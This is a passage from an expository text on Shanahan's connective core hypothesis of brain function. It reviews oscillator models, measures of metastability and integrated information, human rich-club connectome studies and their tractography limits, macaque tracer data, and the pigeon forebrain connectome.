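Neither index distinguishes a system that keeps returning to one coalition from a system with a large repertoire. For this Shanahan introduced coalition entropy. A community counts as a member of the current coalition if its synchrony is above 0.8. Eight communities can therefore form 2⁸ = 256 different coalitions, if one includes the coalition with no members. If p(s) is the fraction of time for which coalition s occurs, the entropy is

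H = −(1/8) × sum over s of p(s) log₂ p(s)

H is 0 if the same coalition is always present, and 1 if all 256 are equally common.

A few imaginary cases show why all three measures are necessary. In the first three rows of the table, synchrony is always exactly 0 or 1, and alternating states take up equal time. The last row is a real run of Shanahan's model.

| Behaviour of the eight communities | λ | χ | H |
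|---|---|---|---|
| Four are always synchronised, four never are | 0 | 0.286 | 0 |
| All eight synchronise and desynchronise together | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Two sets of four take turns | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| Shanahan's sample run | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.634 |

The two sets that take turns score highest on the first two measures, but they produce only two coalitions.

### A narrow band between order and disorder

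Shanahan ran 500 trials with random values of β between 0 and π/4. At β = 0 the oscillators hardly synchronised. Above about 0.4, nearly all the communities tended towards full synchrony. Metastability and the chimera index peaked between 0.05 and 0.15, and coalition entropy slightly later, between 0.1 and 0.2. The interesting behaviour therefore occurs when the lag is about 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, short of a quarter cycle.

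The sample run in the table comes from this band. Its metastability of 0.0542 is about two thirds of the practical maximum. Its coalition entropy of 0.6341 is a fraction of the 8 bits that 256 equally likely coalitions would give, which makes it 0.6341 × 8 = 5.07 bits. A system that divided its time equally among about 34 (2^5.07) coalitions would have the same entropy. The network may have visited many more than 34, because rare coalitions add little to the entropy.

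Between times 250 and 270 in this run, three communities were highly synchronised, three were largely unsynchronised and two were in between. Between times 310 and 330, a different set was synchronised. Shanahan also measured whether pairs of communities were in step with each other. At time 290, one community was in step with five others, and two were left out. By time 320, three of the five had dropped out and those two had joined. This closely matches the behaviour he expected of coalitions in the brain.

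Coalition entropy, however, does not use the measure of synchrony between pairs of communities. Two communities that are each perfectly synchronised internally, but half a cycle apart, count as members of the same coalition even though their synchrony with each other is zero. Some of the coalitions counted could therefore consist of two rival groups, so the entropy figure cannot support Shanahan's claim that one coalition excludes the others.

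Shanahan could not explain why the communities alternate, and he left the mechanism as an open problem. In the critical band, the forces that pull the oscillators' phases together roughly balance the forces that push them apart, and the dominant force in each community keeps changing. Neither noise nor differences between oscillators can cause these changes, because the model has no noise and its oscillators are identical.

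### Coalitions without a core

The network has modules but no connector hubs. Every oscillator has exactly 63 links, about half of them outside its own module. The formula for the participation coefficient gives each oscillator a score of about 0.7, out of a maximum of 0.875 for eight modules. Because all the oscillators are similarly well connected to other modules, no small set of them could serve as a core.

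The simulation shows that coalitions can form and break up without a connective core. This supports the part of Shanahan's theory about dynamics, but it means that metastable activity in a brain is not evidence of a core. The model also leaves out most of what a workspace is supposed to do. Its oscillators carry no content and have no shared, limited-capacity resource to compete for.

Caprioglio and Berthouze (2024), in *Emergence of metastability in frustrated oscillatory networks*, tested the role of modules more strictly by building networks with no hubs and no rich club. They nested small modules of oscillators inside two large populations representing the brain's two hemispheres. They used a single parameter to shift links from between the populations to within them, keeping the average number of links per oscillator constant. At 0, modules in different populations were as likely to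 be linked as modules in the same one. At 0.5, links within a population were three times as likely as links between populations, and at 1 the populations were completely separate.

With β at 0.1, these networks produced metastable states inside the small modules, and both chimera and metastable states at the level of the populations. Caprioglio and Berthouze also partly explained this behaviour. Small modules settle faster than the whole network, and metastability appears inside them once the gap between the fast and slow time scales reaches a critical size. Their model applies the lag only between modules, while the lag in Shanahan's network is the same everywhere, so the explanation may not apply to his network.

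Coalitions can form and break up even without modules. In *Metastability induced by non-reciprocal adaptive couplings in Kuramoto models*, Nag Chowdhury and Meyer-Ortmanns (2026) linked every oscillator to every other one and let the strength of the links change over time. In one direction, links between oscillators that were in phase quickly grew stronger. In the other direction, links changed slowly by the opposite rule. The oscillators gathered into two clusters half a cycle apart, and from time to time an oscillator switched clusters. In a run with 20 oscillators, the clusters went from 14 and 6 members to 16 and 4. This happened without noise or a phase lag. Nag Chowdhury and Meyer-Ortmanns chose the two opposing rules to explore their mathematical effect and did not base them on neurological experiments, so the model shows what is possible rather than how a brain works.

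### What hubs and a rich club add

A core might still give a network a larger repertoire of coalitions. Senden, Deco and colleagues (2014) investigated this in *Rich club organization supports a diverse set of functional network configurations*, using a spin-glass model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each node has two states, and the network settles into stable configurations, called attractors, much as a Hopfield net does. In *How anatomy shapes dynamics*, Deco, Senden and Jirsa (2012) ran a similar model on a map of human brain wiring and found that it had many attractors.

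In 2014, Senden and colleagues used scale-free networks as their comparison. In these networks, most nodes have few links and a few nodes, the hubs, have very many. They found that a rich club increased the number of attractors beyond what the scale-free pattern alone produced. Rich-club members were also important for drawing nodes with few links into joint patterns of activity. The larger repertoire of attractors also appeared in human anatomical data.

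This directly supports the idea that a densely linked set of hubs is useful, since it separates the effect of links among the hubs from the effect of having hubs at all. But the simulations only count the configurations available to a network, whereas Shanahan's oscillators moved from one configuration to the next.

A later model, described in *Cortical rich club regions can organize state-dependent functional network formation* (Senden, Reuter and colleagues, 2017), reproduced brain activity at rest and during several tasks. In the model, rich-club regions mostly oscillated during tasks but not at rest, and their oscillations could synchronise a set of previously unsynchronised regions. This resembles the coupling role that Shanahan gives to the connective core.

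Other simulations suggest a smaller benefit. Zamora-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*, studied wiring maps of a worm, the cat, the macaque and the human. For each map they calculated how strongly the activity of every pair of nodes would be correlated. If all nodes act independently, the correlations are all near 0, and if all are synchronised, they are all near 1. Neither case is complex. Their measure of functional complexity is therefore highest when the correlations are spread evenly over the whole range:

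C = 1 − [m / (2(m − 1))] × sum over bins of |p − 1/m|

Here m is the number of bins into which the range is divided, and p is the share of pairs in each bin.

The team compared each brain network with null networks that kept each node's number of links but lost the modules, and with others that kept the modules but lost the hubs. In all four species, both kinds of null network had lower peak complexity than the real network, so hubs and modules each contributed to that complexity.

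To test the links among the hubs, the team removed all the rich-club links from each map and compared the result with 100,000 random removals of the same number of other links. In the macaque, complexity fell from 0.646 to 0.615, and none of the random removals lowered it as much. The result was similarly clear in the worm, and in the cat only 1.5% of random removals lowered complexity more. In the human map, complexity fell only from 0.588 to 0.579, and 22% of the random removals lowered it more. By this measure, hubs matter in the human brain, but there is little evidence that the links among them, on which Shanahan's stricter definition of the core depends, have any special importance.

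Zamora-López and colleagues also recall an older experiment by Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, in which a program evolved networks by keeping those with the most complex activity in each generation and rewiring them slightly. These networks developed modules but neither hubs nor a rich club. Selecting for complex activity alone does not seem to produce a core, so if brains have one, another pressure, such as the need to limit wiring, may be responsible.

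### Models with the wiring of the human brain

In 2011 Joana Cabral and colleagues used real brain networks instead of invented ones. *Neurocomputational Model of EEG Complexity during Mind Wandering* describes this kind of model, in which each oscillator represents a region of the cortex and the links come from a map of human brain wiring by Hagmann and colleagues. Signals take time to travel between regions, and these delays act much like Shanahan's fixed lag. The 2011 model produced metastable activity resembling that of the default mode network, a set of regions that is especially active when people are at rest.

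Shanahan reports that his model, combined with Cabral's methods, predicts human fMRI data well under several experimental conditions, but only when it is tuned to the metastable regime. In a 2014 study from this line of work, he, Peter Hellyer and others looked at how two large brain networks affect attention by changing the dynamics of the whole brain.

A more flexible model gives a similar result. In *The dynamics of resting fluctuations in the brain*, Deco, Kringelbach and colleagues (2017) modelled each region as either a noisy unit without a rhythm of its own or a steady oscillator, depending on one parameter. The model matched fMRI recordings best when the parameter was close to the boundary between the two. It reproduced both the average correlations between regions and how these changed over time. High metastability appeared only in this narrow range, so the team concluded that the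 resting brain is maximally metastable. Purely oscillatory settings also fit the data fairly well at one point, but less well, and the fit was extremely sensitive to the exact values.

These fits are better evidence about brains than the behaviour of an invented network. But they provide little evidence about the connective core, because the models include the whole wiring map, with its modules, hubs and distances. To isolate the contribution of the hubs, researchers have to change only the hubs, for example with simulated lesions. The best fit in the model by Deco and colleagues also depends on noise, which Shanahan's oscillators do not need.

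### Integrated information in the same network

A different way to study coalitions is to ask whether the communities really affect one another. Integrated information, the central quantity of Tononi's integrated information theory of consciousness, measures how much better one can predict a system's future from the whole than from its parts taken separately. For a system split into two parts, the basic formula is

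φ = I(whole) − I(part 1) − I(part 2)

where I is the number of bits that the present state of something provides about its own state some time later.

Three imaginary pairs of communities illustrate the calculation. Each community is either synchronised (1) or not (0). If each community keeps its own state, the whole predicts 2 bits and each part predicts 1, so φ = 0. If the two swap states at every step, the whole still predicts 2 bits but neither part predicts anything about itself, so φ = 2. If both always share one state and keep it, the whole predicts only 1 bit and each part also predicts 1, so φ = −1. This value is negative because the parts hold the same information and the formula subtracts it twice. A revised formula adds the shared information back, giving 0 in the last case.

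In *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, including Shanahan, applied the revised version to a network almost identical to Shanahan's own. They recorded which of the eight communities were synchronised at each moment, considered every way of dividing the communities into two groups, and used the division that lost the least information. Integrated information was zero when the oscillators were unsynchronised, peaked in the critical band, and fell again as they approached full synchrony. It peaked at the same point as coalition entropy, but its peak was much narrower than those of entropy and metastability, so variable activity is not enough for the communities to form an integrated whole.

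Mediano and colleagues ran each simulation for 5 million steps, or about 40,000 cycles at the natural frequency, and the fluctuations persisted. The length matters because short trials like Shanahan's might show only a temporary phase of the network's behaviour. Panaggio and Abrams report that on a finite ring of oscillators, chimera states are long-lived transients that eventually disappear.

In integrated information theory, integrated information is supposed to measure consciousness. The 2021 study sets that claim aside and uses it only as a measure of complexity. The peak in integrated information would be poor evidence for a connective core in any case, because the network that produces it has no hubs. When the team flipped 5% of the recorded states at random, about 70% of the integrated information disappeared, so it would also be hard to detect in noisy brain recordings.

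### Does variance in synchrony measure metastability?

In an earlier paper on the same network, *Integrated Information and Metastability in Systems of Coupled Oscillators*, Mediano, Farah and Shanahan (2016) exposed a weakness in Shanahan's measures by shuffling the recorded moments into random order. Integrated information fell to zero, but λ and coalition entropy stayed exactly the same, because neither depends on the order of events. A metastable system should dwell near one state before it moves on, and shuffling removes this dwelling without changing either measure.

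There is also some confusion about which synchrony to use. The review *Metastability demystified* (Hancock, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) describes Shanahan's measure as the variability of synchrony across the whole system, and many studies of brain recordings calculate it that way. The original λ averages the variance of synchrony within each community. The two methods can give very different results. In the table's example of two sets of four that take turns synchronising, half the network is synchronised at every moment, so synchrony across the whole network stays at 0.5 and its variance is zero, while λ is 0.25.

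The choice of measure affects what one can conclude about hubs. *Linking functional connectivity and dynamic properties of resting-state networks* compared widely connected fMRI networks with those specialised for sight, hearing or movement. Variability in synchrony was lowest in two of the widely connected networks. This does not necessarily contradict Shanahan's expectation that one coalition after another will occupy the hubs, because the study measured synchrony only within each network. Variability would also be low if a network's regions rarely acted together because they were in synchrony with different regions in other networks.

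Researchers disagree about what metastability means. Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability*, found half a dozen formulations in neuroscience. Some require changes between states to be spontaneous, others require an outside cause, and some count only states that recur. They propose a broad definition that covers most of these formulations, in which a metastable regime is a long-lived but transient period of activity.

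Hancock and colleagues prefer a narrower definition of metastability, in which a system moves among regions called saddles. A saddle attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others, as a mountain pass does with a rolling ball. The system slows down near a saddle and then leaves without any push. A multistable system, by contrast, has several true attractors, and only noise can move it from one to another.

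The two definitions differ on how to classify a ball that sits in one of two hollows while random kicks occasionally send it over the hill between them. Rossi and colleagues would call its behaviour metastable, because the ball stays in each hollow for a long time but the kicks eventually move it. Hancock and colleagues would call it a standard case of multistability. Shanahan's network has no noise, so noise cannot end its coalitions. But according to Hancock and colleagues, nobody has formally investigated whether the network contains saddles, so it is still unclear whether it is metastable under the narrower definition.

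High variance in synchrony cannot establish that a brain is metastable, because multistability or random fluctuation could also produce it. It can still be a useful marker of brain health. The review cites studies in which it was lower in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people, and one in which it was higher in some brain networks of people with schizophrenia. Hancock and colleagues conclude that neither theory nor experiment has yet shown that brains are metastable rather than multistable.

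The connective core hypothesis would need little revision if noise drives the switching, because this would also produce a series of temporary coalitions that could compete for hubs in the same way. However, Shanahan's explanation of how a coalition can end through its own internal activity would have to change.

How long a system stays in each state may help settle the matter. If noise alone ends a state, and the chance of escape is the same at every moment, these dwell times should follow an exponential distribution, in which the shortest stays are the most common. In two simulations of brain-wide activity, they instead followed a gamma distribution, which can peak at a longer duration. However, a model with noise-driven switching has reproduced how the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second, grows and fades in people at rest. Hancock and colleagues consider dwell times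 a promising test but note that there is still no firm theoretical reason for metastable systems to produce a gamma distribution.

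## Maps of the human brain's wiring

Several of the simulations used maps of human white matter, and Shanahan used one to suggest where the connective core lies. These maps come from diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water. Water diffuses more easily along an axon than across its membrane, so where many axons run side by side, it diffuses fastest in the direction of the bundle.

### From a scan to a network

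Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*, describe the procedure that produced Shanahan's map. They made a diffusion scan and an ordinary anatomical scan of each brain. Software used the anatomical scan to separate grey matter from white matter and divide the cortex into 66 regions along visible landmarks. It then split these regions into 998 parcels of about 1.5 square centimetres each, which served as the nodes of a finer network.

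The next step is tractography, in which a program estimates the paths of the fibre bundles. The program places starting points throughout the white matter and traces a path outwards from each one in 1-millimetre steps. At every step it follows the direction of strong diffusion closest to its current heading, and it stops if the path bends more sharply than 30 degrees per millimetre. A path is complete when both ends have left the white matter. Hagmann and colleagues used about 3 million starting points, and between half and two thirds of the paths joined two parts of the cortex. Researchers call these paths fibres or streamlines, but each one is an estimate, not an observed axon.

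Two parcels have a link if at least one streamline joins them. The weight of the link is a density:

w ∝ (sum of 1/length over the streamlines) / (S₁ + S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the surface areas of the two parcels. Dividing by area prevents a large parcel from gaining weight merely because it is a bigger target. Dividing by length corrects another bias. A tract that is twice as long takes up about twice as much of the image, so the program starts about twice as many streamlines inside it.

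Some analyses also need a threshold. In one analysis, Hagmann and colleagues kept only 10,000 links in each brain and ignored differences in their weight.

### The map Shanahan used

Hagmann and colleagues scanned five healthy men aged 24 to 32. About 3% of the possible links between parcels were present. Some parcels had about ten times as many links as others, but the network lacked the few enormous hubs of a scale-free network.

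The 66 regions formed six modules. Each hemisphere had one frontal module and one that covered the temporal and parietal areas at the side of the brain. The other two modules lay along the midline and included regions from both hemispheres. One was centred on the posterior cingulate cortex. The other was centred on the precuneus, which is at the back of the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the nearby visual cortex.

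A region counted as a connector hub if its links had above-average total weight and its participation coefficient was at least 0.3. All the connector hubs lay along the midline. They included the precuneus, the paracentral lobule and two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, in both hemispheres. If the two midline modules are treated as one, its links to other modules account for more than 70% of the total link weight between modules.

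Shanahan counted 12 connector hubs on this map and proposed that the brain's connective core runs along the midline. He emphasized the precuneus, which other studies had linked to mental imagery and the recall of past events.

The "structural core" that Hagmann and colleagues name in their title is a different set of regions. They identified it partly with k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes nodes with fewer than k links until every remaining node has at least k, and then raises k. The nodes that remain longest are in the most densely connected part of the network, but being in that part is not the same as linking different modules. In the twelve-node network with three hubs, every node remains at k = 3. At k = 4 the method removes the ordinary nodes first, which leaves each hub with only two links, so it removes the hubs too and gives all twelve nodes the same score.

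The structural core consists of eight regions in each hemisphere, chosen by their combined ranking on six measures. It includes the precuneus and the paracentral lobule but not the anterior cingulate, although the anterior cingulate is a connector hub. It also includes the cortex along the superior temporal sulcus, even though Hagmann and colleagues classify that region as a provincial hub. The connector hubs are therefore a better place to look for Shanahan's core on this map than the structural core.

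The location of these hubs raises a problem for the hypothesis. The precuneus and posterior cingulate are part of the default mode network, and their activity falls when people concentrate on a task, but Shanahan's theory predicts that the hubs should be most involved when a task is new. He suggests that coalitions draw on the default mode network when the mind wanders, and on a separate "cognitive control network" when a task is difficult or unfamiliar. This second network includes parts of the prefrontal, anterior cingulate and parietal cortex. His suggestion is plausible, since a region can still communicate when its average activity is lower, but it makes the core less like a single structure that every conscious content must occupy.

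### A rich club in the human brain

Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, tested whether the hubs have more links to one another than their degrees would predict, which Hagmann and colleagues had not done. They studied 21 healthy people. Their network had 82 regions, 68 in the cortex and 14 below it, and they kept a link if it appeared in at least 75% of the participants. A region had 12 links on average.

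They compared this network with 1,000 null networks that preserved the degree of every region. With unweighted links, the hubs had more links to one another than in the null networks for degree cut-offs from 11 to 17 (p = 0.028). The result was stronger when they weighted each link by its number of streamlines (p < 0.001). At a cut-off of 17, the club had 12 members: the precuneus, superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex, hippocampus, putamen and thalamus, each in both hemispheres.

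Van den Heuvel and Sporns then calculated the shortest paths between regions outside the club. Of these paths, 89% passed through at least one member, compared with an average of 32% for random sets of 12 regions. Two thirds used at least one link between members, compared with 4% for the random sets. Deleting all the links within the club reduced the network's global efficiency by 18%, whereas deleting the same total weight elsewhere reduced it by about 5% at most.

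The comparison with random sets exaggerates how special the club is, because any set of highly connected regions lies on many shortest paths, whether or not those regions are linked to one another. A better baseline is the share of paths through the same regions in null networks with the same degrees. Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012) made this comparison in *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*. For the larger of the clubs they examined, the share was 87.6% in the real network and 81.1% in the null networks. The number of links its members have therefore accounts for most of the apparent traffic through that club.

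A follow-up to the human study, *High-cost, high-capacity backbone for global brain communication* (2012), used two new groups of 40 people. In these data, 69% of the shortest paths went through the rich club. Many of them led from regions with few links to regions with more, crossed the club, and then led back to regions with fewer links. This is close to Shanahan's description of influence that funnels into the core and fans out from it. However, the paths were calculated from a map, and signals in the brain need not take the shortest route.

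The follow-up also estimated that the club's internal links accounted for 40% of the network's total communication cost, more than their density alone would predict. A brain with hubs needs less wiring than one that connects everything to everything, but the links among the hubs have a high communication cost. Saving wiring therefore cannot be the whole reason brains have these links. They must bring some benefit, or be a side effect of something that does. Van den Heuvel and Sporns suggest that the benefit is resilience, because a dense club can keep working if one hub fails.

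### Where the rich club and the connective core differ

In 2012 Shanahan cited the human rich club as evidence for a connective core. The precuneus belongs to both, but the studies behind the two differ in ways that affect which regions count as members.

| | Hagmann and colleagues | van den Heuvel and Sporns |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 men | 15 men and 6 women |
| Regions in the main map | 66, all cortical | 82, including 14 below the cortex |
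| Modules | 6 | 4 |
| Participation needed for a connector hub | 0.3 | Above 0.5 |
| How they chose the central regions | Combined ranking on six measures | High degree and dense links to one another |

The definition of a rich club doesn't refer to modules, so a region can belong to one even if most of its links stay inside a single module. Shanahan's original 2010 definition of the connective core requires core hubs to be connector hubs. Van den Heuvel and Sporns found that the three cortical members of their rich club were connector hubs, while the thalamus and putamen were provincial hubs. The thalamus and putamen would therefore not be core hubs under Shanahan's definition, though either could still enter the weighted version of the core through a strong link to a core hub.

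Whether a hub is classed as provincial or connector depends on how the network is divided into modules. The four modules in the 2011 study were roughly the front and back of each hemisphere. If an algorithm divided the same network into more modules, some links that now stay inside a module would cross between modules, and a provincial hub could become a connector hub.

Shanahan called Hagmann's map provisional because it left out the structures below the cortex. *The global communication pathways of the human brain* (2025) includes these structures and the cerebellum, and finds that most members of the whole brain's rich club are subcortical. Its map has 718 regions, fine enough to separate parts of a single subcortical structure. The network's modules mix cortical, subcortical and cerebellar regions, so they don't follow the familiar anatomical divisions.

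If the club is mainly subcortical, the general idea of a core still holds, but its likely location changes. Shanahan's 2012 version places the core in the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the putamen but not the thalamus. If the thalamus is one of the most central hubs, he would have to extend the core beyond the telencephalon or explain why the thalamus has a different role.

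### False and missing fibres

All these results depend on tractography, which can show connections that do not exist and miss ones that do. A diffusion scan divides the brain into volumes about 2 millimetres across, and each can contain fibre bundles that run in several directions. If two bundles meet, the scan may not show whether they cross or touch and turn away, so tractography can trace the wrong path. Van den Heuvel and Sporns used a type of scan that gives only one main direction per volume, and they warn that their map may lack some links for this reason. Hagmann and colleagues used a method that can detect several directions.

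Gajwani, Oldham and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can hubs of the human connectome be identified consistently with diffusion MRI?* that reducing the number of missed connections tends to increase the number of false ones, and vice versa. Deterministic tractography follows a single best direction at each step, while probabilistic tractography samples from a range of plausible directions. Probabilistic methods find more of the real connections but also produce more false ones.

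A map of a sparse network can easily contain many false links, because so many pairs of regions are unconnected. A network of 82 regions has 3,321 pairs. Suppose 500 of them have a real connection, and a program finds 90% of these but also wrongly links 10% of the other pairs. The map then has 450 real links and 282 false ones, so almost four in ten of its links are false.

False links are also likely to create false connector hubs. In the three-hub version of the twelve-node network, every unlinked pair consists of nodes from different groups, so any false link joins two groups. A single false link from A2 to B2 raises A2's degree from 3 to 4 and its participation from 0 to 0.375. With all links weighted equally, A2 and B2 then pass both of Hagmann's tests for a connector hub.

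Hagmann and colleagues checked their method by scanning one participant again days later, and the two maps agreed well (r² = 0.78). They also scanned one hemisphere of a macaque brain and compared the result with published tracer studies. Of the fibres they reconstructed, 78.9% matched a known connection, 6.1% ran where tracer studies had found none, and 15.0% ran where it was unknown whether a connection existed. This suggests that the method produces few false fibres, but it does not measure the share of real connections that the scan missed.

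Hagmann and colleagues also added random errors to their maps and found that the main conclusions survived. But the errors of tractography are not random. They note that their method may miss small tracts and connections from the side of one hemisphere to the other hemisphere, because these pass through a region of tangled white matter. Missing them would make regions at the side of the brain appear less connected than they are, and the midline, where Shanahan located the core, would look more central by comparison.

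### Do the hubs stay in the same place?

If the hubs are a property of the brain, different reasonable ways of analysing the same scans should find them in the same regions. Gajwani and colleagues tested this with scans of 294 healthy young adults. They combined ten tractography procedures, four divisions of the cortex and 44 ways of merging individual maps into one group map, producing 1,760 versions of the human connectome.

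The location of the strongest hubs depended on the type of tractography. In a division of the cortex into 200 regions, deterministic tractography placed them around the paracentral lobule and the supplementary motor area, while probabilistic tractography placed them in the primary visual areas. Gajwani and colleagues measured the agreement between pairs of procedures with a rank correlation that controlled for region size. It averaged 0.64 among deterministic procedures and 0.67 among probabilistic ones, but only 0.30 between the two kinds. Some pairs did not agree at all. The method of merging the individual maps made little difference.

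The paracentral lobule is on Hagmann's list of connector hubs, so the deterministic results fit Shanahan's proposal fairly well. A core centred on the primary visual cortex would make much less sense, because that area specialises in an early stage of vision.

Size is another problem. In 69% of the versions, a region's connectivity had a correlation of more than 0.70 with its surface area, so drawing one boundary differently can make a region into a hub. Van den Heuvel and Sporns saw signs of this when they repeated their analysis with 1,170 small cortical parcels. The precuneus and superior frontal cortex still contained more than their share of club members, but the superior parietal cortex contained only about as many as its size would predict. The pericalcarine cortex, which contains the primary visual area, had the greatest excess, with 3.82 times its expected share in both hemispheres.

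Gajwani and colleagues also tested whether the brain has hubs, regions that are far better connected than the rest. They checked whether the distribution of connectivity across regions had a heavier tail than an exponential distribution, which would indicate such hubs. Only 25% to 39% of the map versions with weighted links had a heavier tail, depending on the measure, as did only 2% to 6% of those with unweighted links. Most of these maps therefore show no obvious gap between better- and worse-connected regions, so any boundary around a core is partly the researcher's choice.

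The study ranked regions by the number and strength of their links but did not test whether they join different modules or form a rich club, so it does not show that a connective core is absent. A core could also exist without a heavy tail, as in the twelve-node network, where the hubs have only two more links than other nodes. But researchers normally pick out connector hubs and rich-club members from the best-connected regions, so uncertainty about which regions those are makes the core uncertain too.

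The finding that hubs form a rich club has been replicated more consistently than any particular list of its members. For example, *Disrupted rich club organization in structural brain networks*, a 2026 comparison of people with depression and healthy volunteers, found a rich club in every group. The members common to all groups included the superior frontal cortex and several regions involved in movement, but not the precuneus.

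### Large modules and functional hubs

Functional networks can be mapped without tracing fibres by tractography. *Meta-connectomic analysis maps consistent, reproducible, and transcriptionally relevant functional connectome hubs* combined resting-state fMRI data from 5,212 healthy young adults in 61 groups. Earlier studies had placed the functional hubs in different regions, but the team obtained a consistent map when it processed all the data in the same way. The groups still differed considerably in almost every part of the brain, perhaps because of differences between scanners.

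Consistency does not show that these regions connect different parts of the brain. In 2013 Jonathan Power and colleagues argued that a region may have a high degree in a functional network simply because it belongs to a large module. Suppose one module has 40 regions and another has 10, activity within each module is strongly correlated, and no links join the two. Every region in the large module then has a degree of 39, and every region in the small one has a degree of 9. A search by degree would classify all 40 regions in the large module as hubs, although none of them links the two modules. The same mistake would recur in every group of participants, because the module would be large in all of them.

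Power and colleagues looked instead for regions that took part in several functional systems, and for places where several systems were close together. The regions they found differed from those in earlier reports, which had emphasised the default mode network. This objection applies to using functional degree as evidence for a core in the precuneus and posterior cingulate, but not to Shanahan's connector hubs.

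### Much denser wiring in tracer studies

Tracer studies in animals are a more sensitive test of which connections exist. *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures* (Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments that injected tracer into 29 of the macaque's 91 cortical areas. The tracer travels backwards along axons, so it labels the neurons that send connections to the injected area. The experiments found 36% more connections than earlier studies, which had missed many sparse, long-distance ones.

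Among the 29 areas, 66% of all possible connections existed. The human network of van den Heuvel and Sporns has about as many nodes as the full macaque map, but each node has an average of only 12 links out of a possible 81, a density of 15%. Some of the difference may be real, since larger brains have sparser connections between areas. The human map also excluded links that appeared in fewer than 75% of people. Even so, the gap suggests that diffusion maps miss many weak connections.

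High density undermines the usual small-world account, in which a few long shortcuts make all paths short. Markov and colleagues simulated networks of different densities and found that above about 42%, adding shortcuts barely reduces the mean path length, because most paths are already short. At a density of 66%, if every pair without a direct link is two steps apart, the mean is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34 steps. Removing the weakest connections, those with fewer than 10 labelled neurons on average, still leaves a density of 53%.

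This also weakens Shanahan's argument that direct connections between all processes would take too much wiring. A brain evidently has room for direct connections between most pairs of whole cortical areas, because most of these connections are very thin. Their strengths vary by a factor of about 100,000. Shanahan can reply that a few axons may not be enough to couple two areas, and that his processes are often much smaller than an area. Only about 5% of cortical connections reach beyond an area's immediate neighbours, so hubs may still be necessary for strong coupling over long distances.

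A dense network can still have a core. Markov and colleagues describe a dense core of areas with the other areas arranged around it. *Connection strength of the macaque connectome augments topological and functional network attributes* reports a rich club in a 91-region macaque network, whether or not links are weighted by strength. But a core can't stand out as much in a dense network. If two thirds of all possible links exist, a club with every possible internal link is only 1.5 times as dense as the whole network.

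Markov and colleagues found that a rule in which the number of connections falls exponentially with distance predicts many features of the macaque network, including its core. The probability that one area sends a connection to another falls from 99% within 10 millimetres to less than 40% beyond 40 millimetres. A core could therefore arise from the layout of the cortex and the resources that long axons require, without any evolutionary pressure for a workspace. The core might still serve as a workspace, but its existence would be weaker evidence that it does.

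### The shape of the cortex as an alternative

The distance rule leads to a more radical objection. If nearby areas have most of the connections, the shape of the cortex might explain brain activity without a detailed wiring map. James Pang and colleagues made this case in 2023. They calculated the natural vibration patterns of the cortical surface, much as one can calculate a drum's tones from its shape, and tried to reproduce maps of brain activity by adding these patterns together. The patterns reproduced the activity more accurately than the same number of patterns based on a connectome. They concluded that activity is better understood as waves that spread across the cortex than as signals exchanged through a complicated network.

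Hubs would have a much smaller role if this result fully explained brain activity, but a set of patterns can describe activity well without reflecting its cause. A sum of simple waves, for example, can reproduce almost any photograph, whatever produced the scene. Brain-activity maps are also fairly smooth, which favours any set of smooth patterns. The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the connectome used, since a map with false and missing fibres may do badly even if the real wiring is important.

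Vohryzek, Sanz-Perl and colleagues, in *Human brain dynamics are shaped by rare long-range connections*, reply that the shape of the cortex reflects local connectivity but not the few connections that run much further than the distance rule predicts. They find that these long-range connections affect brain activity beyond the effect of shape. A connective core would need such connections to join distant modules, so their result leaves a core possible, although it concerns long-range connections in general and not only those between hubs.

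### What a wiring map can show about broadcast

An accurate wiring map could show that a set of hubs has the connections needed to reach the rest of the brain. It could also count against the hypothesis, for example if the proposed hubs had no routes to large parts of the cortex. Even an incomplete map can help researchers choose which regions to record from or stimulate.

Diffusion scans do not show which way signals travel along a fibre, so Hagmann and colleagues treat every link as running both ways. If most of the axons ran only into a hub, the hub could collect information but not broadcast it. The scans also do not show whether a connection excites or inhibits its target. The competition between Shanahan's coalitions depends on how much information a hub can handle at once, which the scans do not show either.

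Researchers can infer broadcast from wiring only by adding assumptions about how regions behave. Fakhar and colleagues (2024) did this with a model in which each region of a brain network maximises its influence on the others. The resulting communication most closely resembled broadcasting, and the regions of the cortical rich club had the most influence. This supports the idea that the hubs are well placed to broadcast. But the model assumes that regions maximise their influence, and that influence spreads through many parallel pathways. The result does not show that real hubs behave in this way, or that one coalition would shut out the rest.

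## Wiring maps of other animals

Shanahan's hypothesis predicts a connective core in every clever animal. Birds are a good test because their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 300 million years ago, and the part of their forebrain that corresponds to the cortex consists mostly of clusters of cells instead of layers.

### The pigeon connectome

When Shanahan looked for a wiring map of a bird's brain, there was none. He recalls that Onur Güntürkün, a specialist in bird brains, told him the data existed but were scattered across tracer studies. The two recruited three more researchers to compile the data. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) presented the result as the first connectome of any vertebrate other than a mammal.

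The team divided the pigeon telencephalon into 52 regions, without distinguishing left from right, and searched more than four decades of tracer studies. For each ordered pair of regions, they entered a 1 if a study had found a connection from the first to the second, and a 0 otherwise. The matrix contains 344 connections out of a possible 52 × 51 = 2,652, or 13%. Each region had been the target of at least one tracer study, so every connection had some chance of being found. But some 0s may be connections that nobody has detected, and regions that many laboratories have studied may look better connected than they are.

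The pigeon forebrain's clustering coefficient was 0.36, compared with 0.25 in null networks with the same degrees, while its mean path was only slightly longer (2.40 steps against 2.31). It is a small-world network by this comparison. The result is less clear against random networks that match only the number of nodes and connections, because the pigeon's paths are 36% longer than theirs. The small-world index, which divides relative clustering by relative path length, is 1.40 in the first comparison and 1.04 in the second.

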